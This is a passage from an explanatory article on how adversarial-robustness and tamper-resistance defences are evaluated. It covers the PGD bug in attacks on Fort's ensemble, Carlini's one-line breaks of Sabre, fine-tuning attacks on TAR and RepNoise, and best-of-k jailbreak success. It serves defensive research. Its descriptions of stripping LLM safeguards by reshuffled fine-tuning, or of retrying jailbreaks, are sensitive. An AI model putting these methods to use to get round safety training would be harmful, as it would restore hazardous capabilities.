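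$$\left|x^{(r)}_i - x^{(r-1)}_i\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{when the threat model required} \quad \left|x^{(r)}_i - x_i\right| \le \epsilon$$

The total change could therefore grow to $r\epsilon$. A pixel value of 50 could rise to 58 in the first round, which is within the limit, then to 66 in the second, and to 210 by the twentieth. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, then about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.54/255 after two, three and four. The last three are slightly below the possible maximums of 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255, probably because few pixels moved the full distance in the same direction every time.

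The mistake was easy to miss because the PGD function itself was correct. It pulled each image back to within 8/255 of the image it had received, but the loop around it passed in the wrong starting image from the second round onwards.

The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* puts the violation of the bound at a factor of 10, while Fort puts it at up to 20, or 160/255. Fort's figure is the bound multiplied by the default number of rounds. His example image is visibly damaged, with a change of 83/255, just over ten times the bound. So 20 is best read as the most the code could allow, and 10 may be closer to what it typically produced.

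The original 4% and 1% are not valid measurements of this defence because some perturbations exceeded the bound. The first round of the attack stayed within it, however, so any image on which that round succeeded was a genuine failure of the defence. The published totals combined these failures with invalid ones, and readers could not separate them.

The team's remedy is to save the adversarial examples and score them with a separate script. The script can load the original photographs from the dataset, measure the largest change to each one, and run the saved images through the complete defence. Because it shares no variables with the attack, it can't reuse a wrong starting image from it. It also scores a randomised defence on fresh random draws. Mądry's group had used the same kind of check in its MNIST contest. This prevents scores that are too low, but it doesn't protect against a weak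 attack.

### The corrected scores

After the team fixed the bound, its attacks still removed most of the defence's robustness. The team used 100 test images from each dataset and ten runs to allow for the defence's randomness. AutoAttack left robust accuracy at 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The team's stronger attacks, combined image by image, reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%.

| Model | Who tested it, and how | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
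|---|---|---|---|
| Three self-ensembles combined | Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| One ResNet152 self-ensemble | Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Public demonstration model | Outside team, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Public demonstration model | Outside team, adaptive attack with the bug | 4% | 1% |
| Public demonstration model | Outside team, corrected attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |
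| ResNet152 self-ensemble, all 54 layers | Fort, adaptive attack | none given | over 20% |

Fixing the bug raised the team's scores by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. The gap between AutoAttack and the adaptive attacks is much larger, at 50.9 and 34.3 points. The report's main conclusion, that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defence's robustness, therefore holds without the oversized perturbations.

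AutoAttack's randomised mode applies EoT, which averages out some of the noise, shifts and colour changes, but it still has to take gradients through CrossMax, with its constantly changing pairs of predictors. An adaptive attacker can avoid this as BPDA does, by computing the gradient through a smoother rule, such as a plain average of the predictors' scores. An attacker can also average over more draws or search for longer. Attacks adapted to the defence removed much of its measured robustness on the same model and with the same bound, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

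The 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is even less impressive than it looks. A program that ignored the photograph and picked one of the ten classes at random would score about 10% under any attack, because no perturbation could affect its choice. On CIFAR-100 the same program would score 1%, so the 13.6% leaves more room for some real robustness. (With only 100 images, either score could easily be several points off for the full test set.)

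The table's two scores of 48% on CIFAR-100 come from different models. The original paper's 48.16% belongs to three combined self-ensembles, while the outside team's starting score of 47.9% belongs to a smaller model based on Fort's public demonstration notebook. The fall from 48% to 14% in the team's test is therefore not a direct refutation of the original claim. The team notes that the larger models were never available to outsiders. The difference between the models is easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding scores are 72% and 62%.

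As with Adversarial Logit Pairing, the outside attack did not strictly refute the headline scores, because it was not run on the models that produced them. But it removed most of the reason to trust those scores, because the larger models use the same noise and combining rule as the smaller one. Their scores also came from the same mode of AutoAttack that had overstated the smaller model's robustness by a factor of more than three.

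### Fort's own score

In his note, Fort reports a new test in which he attacked a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of ResNet152, with perturbations kept within 8/255. He found a "preliminary" robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He contrasts this with the near-zero result in the first version of the attack report and concludes that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness.

His figure doesn't conflict with the team's 13.6% because the two come from different models. Fort describes his as significantly stronger than the demonstration version that the team attacked. But the figures can't show how much stronger it is, because Fort wrote his own attack. If it searched less effectively than the team's combined attacks, that could explain some or all of the difference. Running both sets of attacks on both models would settle the question, but that would require the weights of Fort's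 model.

The score is hard to judge because the note doesn't state the number of test images, the number of PGD steps or random draws, or an exact result. Fort calls the figure preliminary, so it is reasonable to treat it only as a rough indication that the stronger model is not completely broken.

Even taken at face value, Fort's new figure is a large downward revision. The original paper reported 46.29% for a ResNet152 self-ensemble on CIFAR-100. If the new result is close to 20%, as his wording suggests, his adaptive attack removed more than half of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured for that kind of model. The model would also fall far below the RobustBench leader's 42.67%, which the paper claimed to have beaten. The new score does rebut the claim of near-zero robustness, as Fort says, but the drop from his earlier result supports the outside team's view that AutoAttack was the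 wrong test for this defence.

### Do some attacks also change what people see?

Fort's second argument is about what the score means. A robustness test with a bound of 8/255 is based on the assumption that such a small change never alters what a person would call the picture. If an attack makes a picture of a house also look like a road to people, a classifier that labels it "road" matches human judgement, but the test counts that label as an error. Fort reports that successful attacks on his stronger model had this effect "not infrequently".

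His evidence comes from a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. He showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and asked them to choose from a limited set of classes. The audience overwhelmingly chose "road" for the house and consistently chose "mountain" for the sea.

The idea is plausible for this defence because an attacker must change the image at several resolutions and affect many layers at once, and such changes may well look more like real objects than like noise. *Ensemble everything everywhere* includes pictures of these changes and proposes that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. The outside team agreed that attacks on the defence produce patterns resembling the target class, and called this perhaps the most convincing sign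 in its favour. The team's corrected scores are evidence against the general proposal, since attacks on this model produce meaningful patterns but the model has little robustness.

Two images can't show how often the effect occurs. Fort chose them himself, the note doesn't give the size of the audience, and a short list of classes makes agreement by chance more likely. CIFAR photographs are also so small that people may find some of them ambiguous before any attack. A proper test would show people the original and altered versions of many images, and include attacks on an ordinary classifier for comparison.

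*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives an idea of the scale such a test might need. Its authors recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images, made up of ten original pictures and four altered copies of each, with bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 over 255. Participants judged whether each image had been altered. That is a different question from Fort's, because a person can notice that a picture of a house has been altered and still see a house. But the same design would work if participants named the object instead.

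The ResNet152 self-ensemble classified 65.71% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly. If Fort's model is similar and its robust accuracy is about 20%, his attack fooled it on roughly 46 of every 100 test images. For the effect to restore the original score of 46%, people would have to agree with the model on about 26 of those 46, or more than half.

Even that might not be enough, because if the version of an image that an attack finds looks like a road to people, another version within the same bound may still look like a house and fool the model. Excusing the first failure would require searching for the second, with an attack designed to change the model's answer without changing people's. Fort's note doesn't report such a search. His argument is a good reason to question whether a change of 8/255 is always harmless, especially for very small photographs, but it doesn't give a corrected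 score.

### Later publications

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning. Fort's note followed on 22 January 2025. It cites the first version of the attack report and doesn't discuss the corrected scores of 10.9% and 13.6%.

Neither side appears to have published another score for the defence since the note and the corrected report. As of July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed two later conference papers by Fort, but judging by their titles, neither is a follow-up. One is about attacks on the internal activations of language models. The other, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), is about gaining robustness by using more computation when a model is in use. The index is incomplete, since its list of recent papers also omits Fort's January note. The figure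 of over 20% is still preliminary, and no one outside the original team has tested the 72% and 48% models.

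## What if the authors change the defence as well as the number?

Fort re-tested his defence with a stronger model than the one outsiders had attacked, but he kept the published method. Other authors respond to an attack by adding a component, cleaning the training data or rewriting the code, and then publish a score for the result. The new score may well be accurate, but it is for a different defence from the one that was attacked.

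Here, a defence means everything between the input and the answer. Retraining the network therefore creates a new defence to test, and so does placing a new filter in front of the same weights. The filtered system may resist images that fooled the old one and fail on images the old one handled correctly.

Suppose the authors publish a score for version 1 of a defence under attack A, and later a score for version 2 under a stronger attack B. With $S(v, a)$ for the robust accuracy of version $v$ under attack $a$, the difference between the two published numbers has two parts:

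$$S(2,B) - S(1,A) = \underbrace{\left[S(1,B) - S(1,A)\right]}_{\text{correcting the score}} + \underbrace{\left[S(2,B) - S(1,B)\right]}_{\text{revising the defence}}$$

Suppose version 1 of a defence scored 60% under attack A but would score 45% under attack B, and version 2 scores 55% under B. If the authors report only that robustness is "now 55%", readers will assume a five-point correction. In fact, version 1's score drops 15 points under B, and the changes in version 2 seem to recover ten of them. Even that gain is doubtful if somebody designed attack B for version 1.

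Running a revised image defence on the altered images saved from an attack on version 1 is a useful check that takes almost no compute. Those images are also legal inputs for version 2, because the perturbation bound limits the distance from the original image, whatever the model. Version 2's accuracy on them is therefore a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy. This upper bound will usually be loose, because the attack targeted version 1, but a low score would show that the revision had failed.

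### Three versions of Sabre

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defence for image classifiers called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Sabre transforms each image to remove adversarial noise before passing it to a classifier. Its authors claimed, among other results, more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation bound of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale.

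Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that no defence can reliably classify digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. Every possible pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can replace every digit with the same grey square. A classifier that receives the same picture for all ten digits can be right only about one time in ten.

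Sabre also reported a case with 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack. In their reply to Carlini, its authors said that the filter removes noise from the inputs, which raises accuracy. That may explain the higher number, but 94% still isn't a usable robustness score, because an attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, which gives 83%.

Carlini then found that the evaluation code applied BPDA to Sabre's filter. BPDA replaces an unusable gradient with an approximation, but the filter's own gradient was usable, so the approximation only weakened the attack. The mistake is understandable, since BPDA is a standard tool for testing defences that filter their inputs. Carlini removed it by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The edit changed only how the attack computed gradients. Images still went through the same filter and classifier, so the new number corrected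 the score of the released defence.

The authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete. They published a second release with a rounding step that their paper doesn't mention. By Carlini's account, they defended the omission by saying that such details weren't fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has little space.

Their position has some merit, because researchers do tidy their code before releasing it and can easily drop a line that seemed unimportant. If the rounding step was in the code that produced the published scores, then the 0% applies to the first release and to the method as the paper describes it, but not to the system the authors tested. Carlini objects that if the step is unnecessary, the defence without it is insecure, and if it is necessary, the paper should have described it. These options are not quite exhaustive, because a seemingly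 minor implementation detail can decide whether a system works. But readers need to know about any detail on which the whole result depends, and one sentence would have been enough to describe it. Restoring the missing step also wouldn't make the 60% claim correct, because the grey square defeats every version of the defence.

### What the rounding step did

Carlini prints the lines of code that set the precision of the rounding. With $\epsilon$ for a setting named "eps", the number of decimal places is

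$$d = \max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\epsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1\right),\; 0\right)$$

The code rounds every value to a whole number if $\epsilon$ is 0.08 or more, and to the nearest tenth if it is smaller. Assuming that "eps" is the perturbation bound and that the step receives pixel values between 0 and 1, the consequences are very different for the two datasets.

On MNIST, where the usual bound is 0.3, the code rounds every pixel to black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, the code rounds it back to 0. The attacker can flip only pixels that started out grey, between about 0.2 and 0.8. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and pure white, with some grey at the edges of the strokes, so the attacker can flip few pixels.

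On CIFAR-10, where the usual bound on the attacker's change to each pixel value is 8/255, or about 0.03, the code rounds values to tenths, which can help the attacker. A value of 0.34 normally rounds to 0.3, but if the attacker raises it by 0.02 to 0.36, it rounds to 0.4, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1. If pixel values are spread evenly, more than half are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work.

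Rounding also has no useful gradient. The authors' code used a substitute that was meant to be differentiable, but its gradient was no good for finding adversarial examples. The attack needed BPDA for this step and the second evaluation had left it out, so Carlini added it, again by editing one line. The first evaluation had made the opposite mistake, using BPDA where it did harm.

This attack was less decisive than the first. On MNIST, Carlini reached a success rate of only 21%, probably because of the rounding rule. Turning every pixel black or white would probably help an ordinary classifier resist the same attack too. To find out how much Sabre's filter contributes, someone would have to test the rounding step without it. A revision can therefore change both the score and the idea it supports.

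The CIFAR-10 result was also weak because the authors had not released a CIFAR-10 checkpoint for this version, so Carlini trained a model himself and attacked that. His result was an upper bound only for his own weights. The authors could fairly answer that he might have trained the model badly or chosen the wrong settings, and they did say that their fix needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini could not rule this out because he had neither their weights nor a description of the adjustment.

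Carlini writes that he emailed the authors six times over six weeks to ask for the missing details, then appealed to the conference's programme chairs, without success. He published on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. In late May the authors sent new code and released a CIFAR-10 checkpoint. The new code changed roughly 300 lines of the repository, and the paper didn't describe these changes either. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

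Disabling a line is legitimate during the search, as BPDA is, if the final test uses the complete defence. Carlini's essay gives few details of this last attack because he thought there was nothing new to learn from it, but anyone with the code can check it. This time the authors had supplied the weights, so they could no longer attribute the failure to his training.

| Version of Sabre | Change to the defence | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
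|---|---|---|---|
| First code release | None | Removed BPDA from the filter | 0% robust accuracy |
| Second code release | Added a rounding step | Added BPDA for the rounding step | 21% attack success on MNIST; CIFAR-10 result open to dispute |
| Third code release, late May 2024 | Changed about 300 lines | Disabled one line during the attack | 0% robust accuracy |

Each row is about a different defence, so the modest result in the second row doesn't make the 0% in the first less serious, and the 0% in the third doesn't show that the second version was equally weak on MNIST. But in each version an outsider found a serious weakness by editing one line, which suggests that the authors had not tried hard to break their own revisions before offering them as fixes. A reader would have good reason to expect little from a fourth version until somebody independent had attacked it.

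### A replacement checkpoint for TAR

Revisions can be much more orderly than this. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method for language models with public weights. One use is to make a model perform badly on questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons, even after an attacker trains it further. The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

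They test the safeguard with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything directly hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Unlike high robust accuracy, a high score after an attack means the safeguard failed.

TAR begins by scrambling the model's internal representations of text from a "forget set" on the hazardous subject. A second stage of training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

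$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\mathrm{TR}})\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\; L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

The first term simulates a tampering attack of up to 64 training steps and penalises the model if it can then predict hazardous text with confidence. The second term rewards the model for behaving as before on a "retain set" of material it should still handle well. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

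Tamirisa and colleagues released their first checkpoints in August 2024. They later found that one of their retain datasets contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so training was preserving some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. They cleaned the data and trained a new model with the same method and settings. In October they announced the new model, TAR-Bio-v2, in their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), and asked readers to "use this model for evaluations".

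By then an outside team had finished testing version 1. The team agreed to report version 2 by default, but its paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024), also includes results for version 1 and labels the two separately wherever it compares them, so readers can see what the revision achieved.

It did fix the fault that the contamination had caused. Version 1 scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the authors' format but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format, without any tampering. Version 2 no longer showed this jump. On other tests the results were mixed:

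| Test | No safeguard | Version 1 | Version 2 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 | lower |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% | higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% | higher |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% | higher |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% | higher |
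| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% | lower |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% | lower |

The clearest loss is in the first row. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 ordinary questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured how predictable an older language model, GPT-2, found the answers. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the perplexity is

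$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means GPT-2 was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Version 2's average of 16.4 is far outside the margin of error because the model often answered with garbled text. Perplexity measures fluency rather than accuracy, so it detects gibberish well enough but would miss a fluent wrong answer.

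The repair is a likely cause. The contaminated retain set held many biology-related examples, which would have trained version 1 to keep responding normally about biology. Removing them led training to erase more of the hazardous material, and apparently some harmless biology with it. This remains a guess because nobody has isolated the effect by retraining with only the harmless examples put back.

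The mathematics score fell from 74.4% in the original model to 1.5% in version 1, then rose to 4.8% in version 2, so the revision did not cause the drop. Version 2 recovered much more in reasoning and programming, though it remained far below the original model. It also answered fewer harmful requests than version 1, but still more than the model with no safeguard.

The TAR paper's measure of general ability would not have revealed the damage to harmless biology. It is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without the subjects related to whatever the safeguard restricts. The model scored 54.9% on it in the first version of the paper and 54.7% after the update. Repeating the original tests on a revised defence is necessary for comparison, but a revision can have side effects that those tests were not designed to find.

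### Separating the repair from the new score

Tamirisa and colleagues also updated their main results. In the first version of the paper, tampering attacks raised the average score on the biosecurity questions to 31.3%, compared with 70.5% for the model with no safeguard. The updated paper reports 35.2%. This slightly higher score doesn't show that the updated model is less resistant to tampering, because the evaluation changed too. The new average covers 26 attacks instead of 28, and it relies on attacks of 500 training steps, while the original attacks ran for 1,000 by default. The authors also corrected a fault in the order in which the attacks read their training data, and began averaging over three random seeds.

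The published figures are $S(1,A)$, the old checkpoint under the old attacks, and $S(2,B)$, the new checkpoint under the new attacks. We would need $S(1,B)$, the old checkpoint under the new attacks, to work out how much of the four-point rise came from the new checkpoint. The change in wording is easier to interpret. The authors first claimed resistance to thousands of steps of further training and now claim resistance to hundreds. That narrows the original claim, and readers of the first version need to know about it whichever checkpoint they use.

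The same paper contains a better-controlled revision. Early versions of TAR failed against an attacker who first trained the model on harmless data and then on hazardous data. The authors added a short version of this attack to TAR's training and compared models trained with and without it:

- Under two longer attacks of the same kind, the average score on the hazardous questions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.
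- Across all 26 attacks, it fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

The authors had trained the model to resist something very similar to the two attacks, so improvement on them alone would prove little. But those two attacks account for less than a quarter of the overall improvement. The other 24 must have recovered about eight points less on average, so the change also helped against attacks that had not prompted it. The result still depends on which attacks the authors chose, and Qi and colleagues pushed version 2 above 60% by repeating some of those attacks with different random seeds. Even so, comparing both models under one fixed list of attacks is the right way to report a revision.

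Asking outsiders to test the newest checkpoint is also reasonable. Someone deciding whether to use TAR today needs results for the best available version, and would learn little from a test of a model with a known data fault. The request becomes a problem only if it leads to the loss of results for the old checkpoint. Anyone who downloaded version 1 in August may still be using it, and the authors cannot withdraw those copies. The August paper also made claims about version 1, which people can check only by testing that version.

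### How to label the versions

A workable rule is to treat any change that could alter the defence's response to a permitted attack as a new version, with its own name and its own line in the results. The old line stays, and a new score goes on it only if that score comes from a test of the old version.

Under this rule, Carlini's first result goes on the same line as Sabre's original score, because he changed only the attack. The rounding step needs a new line, even if the classifier's weights stayed the same. TAR's cleaned data also needs a new line, and its authors provided one by giving the new checkpoint a different name and explaining the change in their paper. The outside team's corrected scores for Fort's defence stay on the same line as the team's earlier scores, because it changed only its attack.

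A version name such as "v2" is only useful if readers can find out exactly what it refers to. For a filter, that means the code revision and every setting that affects the output. These settings include the assumed perturbation bound if the filter adapts to it, as Sabre's rounding step appears to. For a trained model, it also means the weights file, which a short digest can identify, as Mądry's group showed with its MNIST contest. The results should identify the attacks just as precisely, because "TAR version 2, 35.2%" is hard to interpret without the list of 26 attacks and their lengths.

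Authors who say their released code was incomplete also need to establish which version produced the score in their paper. If they still have that code and its weights, they can publish them with the original score. If they don't, a good result for a later version can't replace a test of the original.

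## Why can the same code give a different number the second time?

Authors who have kept their code, weights, settings and test images can rerun the same evaluation and still get a different score. Some of the difference comes from random choices in the attack or the defence, and some from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The score can also change because someone replaced a part of the evaluation that seemed interchangeable, such as the sample of test images.

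Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PGD uses these numbers to pick its starting point, and a randomised defence uses them to draw its noise. A tampering attack uses them mainly to shuffle its training data. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to adjust the weights left by the previous step, so a different order leads to a different final model.

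Random draws usually have little effect on the score for image attacks, because each image gets its own draws, and lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out over a thousand images. The scores for Croce and Hein's randomised defences fit this pattern, mostly varying by well under a point between runs. A tampering attack, by contrast, produces one model that answers every test question. If the order of the data happens to suit the defender, the whole score shifts in the defender's favour.

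### Five runs instead of one

Qi and colleagues measured this effect on TAR and on RepNoise, another safeguard for language models with public weights. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced RepNoise to stop attackers from training a model to answer harmful questions. It adjusts the model's weights to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

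The stability term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The noise term pushes the model's internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. The ascent term measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers, and because it is subtracted, training makes those predictions worse. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two terms.

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and then attacked it by training it further on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Across six attacks, the average score ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model and from 0.08 to 0.13 for the defended one.

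The original code had shuffling switched off and always chose the model's most likely next word, so it had no randomness. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published scores with this code. They then switched shuffling on, kept the same checkpoint, data and scoring, and ran each attack five times. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights), the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

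The results for TAR were similar. Before any attack, the TAR model scores about 25% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. The TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks in this experiment failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different seeds. The published scores again fell within the ranges they observed, but the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the model without the safeguard.

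Chance variation in the questions can't explain a jump of that size. The biosecurity test has 1,273 questions, so the standard error (typical sampling error) of a 60% score is about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison with the published values is slightly uncertain, though, because some of those values may belong to an older checkpoint. Qi and colleagues attacked version 2 of the checkpoint, but they describe a paper with 28 attacks, which matches the first version of the TAR paper. Either way, the runs above 60% are equally strong evidence against version 2.

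TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data. Qi and colleagues found that a later call to a software library could put the data back into a fixed order, or replace the user's seed with a default one. Someone who tried five seeds might have got five identical results and concluded that the attack didn't depend on luck. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the data before the call. The TAR authors' correction to the data order may have addressed the same fault.

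In some attacks on TAR, Qi and colleagues saw extremely large gradients during the first few training steps. They suspected that these gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights that ruin the model's performance, and that TAR may depend on this instability for some of its protection. If so, the order of the training examples could matter a lot, because the seed determines which examples are in the first few batches, and those batches could determine whether an attack recovers the hazardous knowledge or merely breaks the model.

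### The average run and the worst run

Anyone who ran the original code on the original data would get RepNoise's published scores again. But those scores came from running the attack with only one order of the training data, and an attacker could use a different one.

Let $p$ be the probability that one run of an attack removes a safeguard. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

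$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p = 0.4$ on each independent run. Authors who run it once have a 60% chance of seeing it fail, and they can report that failure honestly. An attacker who runs it $k = 5$ times has a $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$ chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose a successful run raises the hazardous-knowledge score to 60% and a failed one leaves it at 25%. These numbers are invented but close to TAR's. The average score is 39%, although no single run produces 39%, and the best of five runs averages about 57%. The average helps predict what one casual attempt will do, but a determined attacker can test all five models and keep the best one.

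Qi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to repeat an attack with several seeds and report the defence's worst result, because defenders can't control which seeds an attacker uses. The same reasoning applies to combining attacks on an image classifier, but a tampering attack produces a complete model, so the natural choice is to report the single most successful run.

A worst result means little without the number of runs, because more runs can only make it worse. A few runs can also easily miss rare successes. Even if $p$ is 0.4, five runs will all fail about 8% of the time. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs six runs if $p$ is 0.4, and 29 if it is 0.1. That could be a lot of computation for a large model, but an attacker who only needs to succeed once may be willing to do it. Publishing the result of every run is the most informative option, because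 readers can then work out both the average and the worst case.

The formula needs more care when the attacker sends requests to a model instead of retraining it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) apply it to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and point out that it assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for repeated tampering attacks, which all start from the same released weights and reshuffle the data each time, but it fits a set of requests poorly because some are much harder than others.

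Suppose single attempts succeed 40% of the time across a set of requests. If every request has the same 40% chance, five attempts at each will succeed on about 92% of the requests. If two fifths of the requests always succeed and the others never do, five attempts will succeed on only 40%. Any value in between is possible, so the single-attempt average doesn't determine how often an attacker who retries will succeed.

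Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to a model while varying how randomly it chose its words. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the most random settings, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. Someone who looked only at the average would have missed most of the change. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a one-attempt rate and a best-of-many rate measure different things, and that comparing them is like judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

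### A different set of test images

Sampling error comes from the choice of test inputs, and it would exist even if the attack and the defence involved no randomness. If 11 of 100 images survive an attack, another 100 images from the same collection might produce 8 survivors or 15. The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ randomly chosen inputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a score of 11%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points on 100 inputs and 0.3 points on 10,000. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice as large. The outside team tested Fort's CIFAR-10 defence on 100 images and got 10.9%, so a full test could plausibly have given anything from about 5% to 17%.

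Repeating an evaluation on the same 100 images doesn't reveal this error. If 11 of the images survive every run and the other 89 never do, the score will be exactly 11% each time, even if those 100 images aren't typical.

Most cases are less extreme. Let $s_i$ be the probability that image $i$ survives one run, and $\bar{s}$ the average of these probabilities. If the random draws are independent from image to image, the variance (the square of the standard error) splits into two parts:

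$$\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i)}_{\text{luck within a run}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{choice of images}}$$

Suppose that 9 of the 100 images always survive, 4 survive half the time, and 87 never do. The average score is again 11%. Randomness within a run contributes a standard error of 1.0 point, and the choice of images contributes 3.0. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of 3.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the 1.0 to about 0.3 but leaves the 3.0 unchanged. Reporting "11%, plus or minus 0.3" would therefore be correct for these 100 images, but the range would be far too narrow for any others.

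More runs reduce only the error from luck, while more images reduce both parts of the error. If computation is limited and the runs already agree closely, it is better to test new images than to run the old ones an eleventh time.

An evaluator comparing two attacks on the same checkpoint can avoid much of the problem by using the same images for both. A sample with many easy images will then raise both scores, so some of the error cancels out of the difference. This requires a record of which images the first evaluation used. "A random sample of 1,000" is enough only if the seed and the code that drew the sample are also published.

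### A newly trained copy

Authors who have lost a model's weights, or outsiders who never had them, can retrain it using the same training procedure. The new model may score differently from the original even if the attack is identical and the test set is large, because training usually starts from random weights or uses a random order of examples, and these change with the seed.

Even with a fixed seed, retraining may not reproduce the old checkpoint. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in tiny rounding effects can produce meaningfully different models. A retrained model can also get examples wrong that its predecessor got right, so two checkpoints could have the same robust accuracy while failing on different images. An evaluator therefore shouldn't combine attack results image by image across checkpoints, even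 if they came from the same training recipe.

Whether this variation belongs in a score's margin of error depends on the claim. Someone downloading a particular checkpoint only needs to know how that checkpoint performs, but someone applying the training method to a new model needs to know how much its results vary between training runs. Qi and colleagues repeatedly attacked a single released checkpoint for each of RepNoise and TAR, so the spread they found came from randomness in the attacks, not in the original training. A claim about the method itself would require training the defence several times and attacking each copy, which could take a lot of compute.

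### Different hardware and software

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is how many inputs the system processes together. A different order can change the rounding, and so the result, by a tiny amount. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. Because the model writes one token at a time and bases each on the previous ones, the rest of the answer may then change too.

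Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how hardware and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four language models in twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so they should have given the same answers in every setup. For example, one model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

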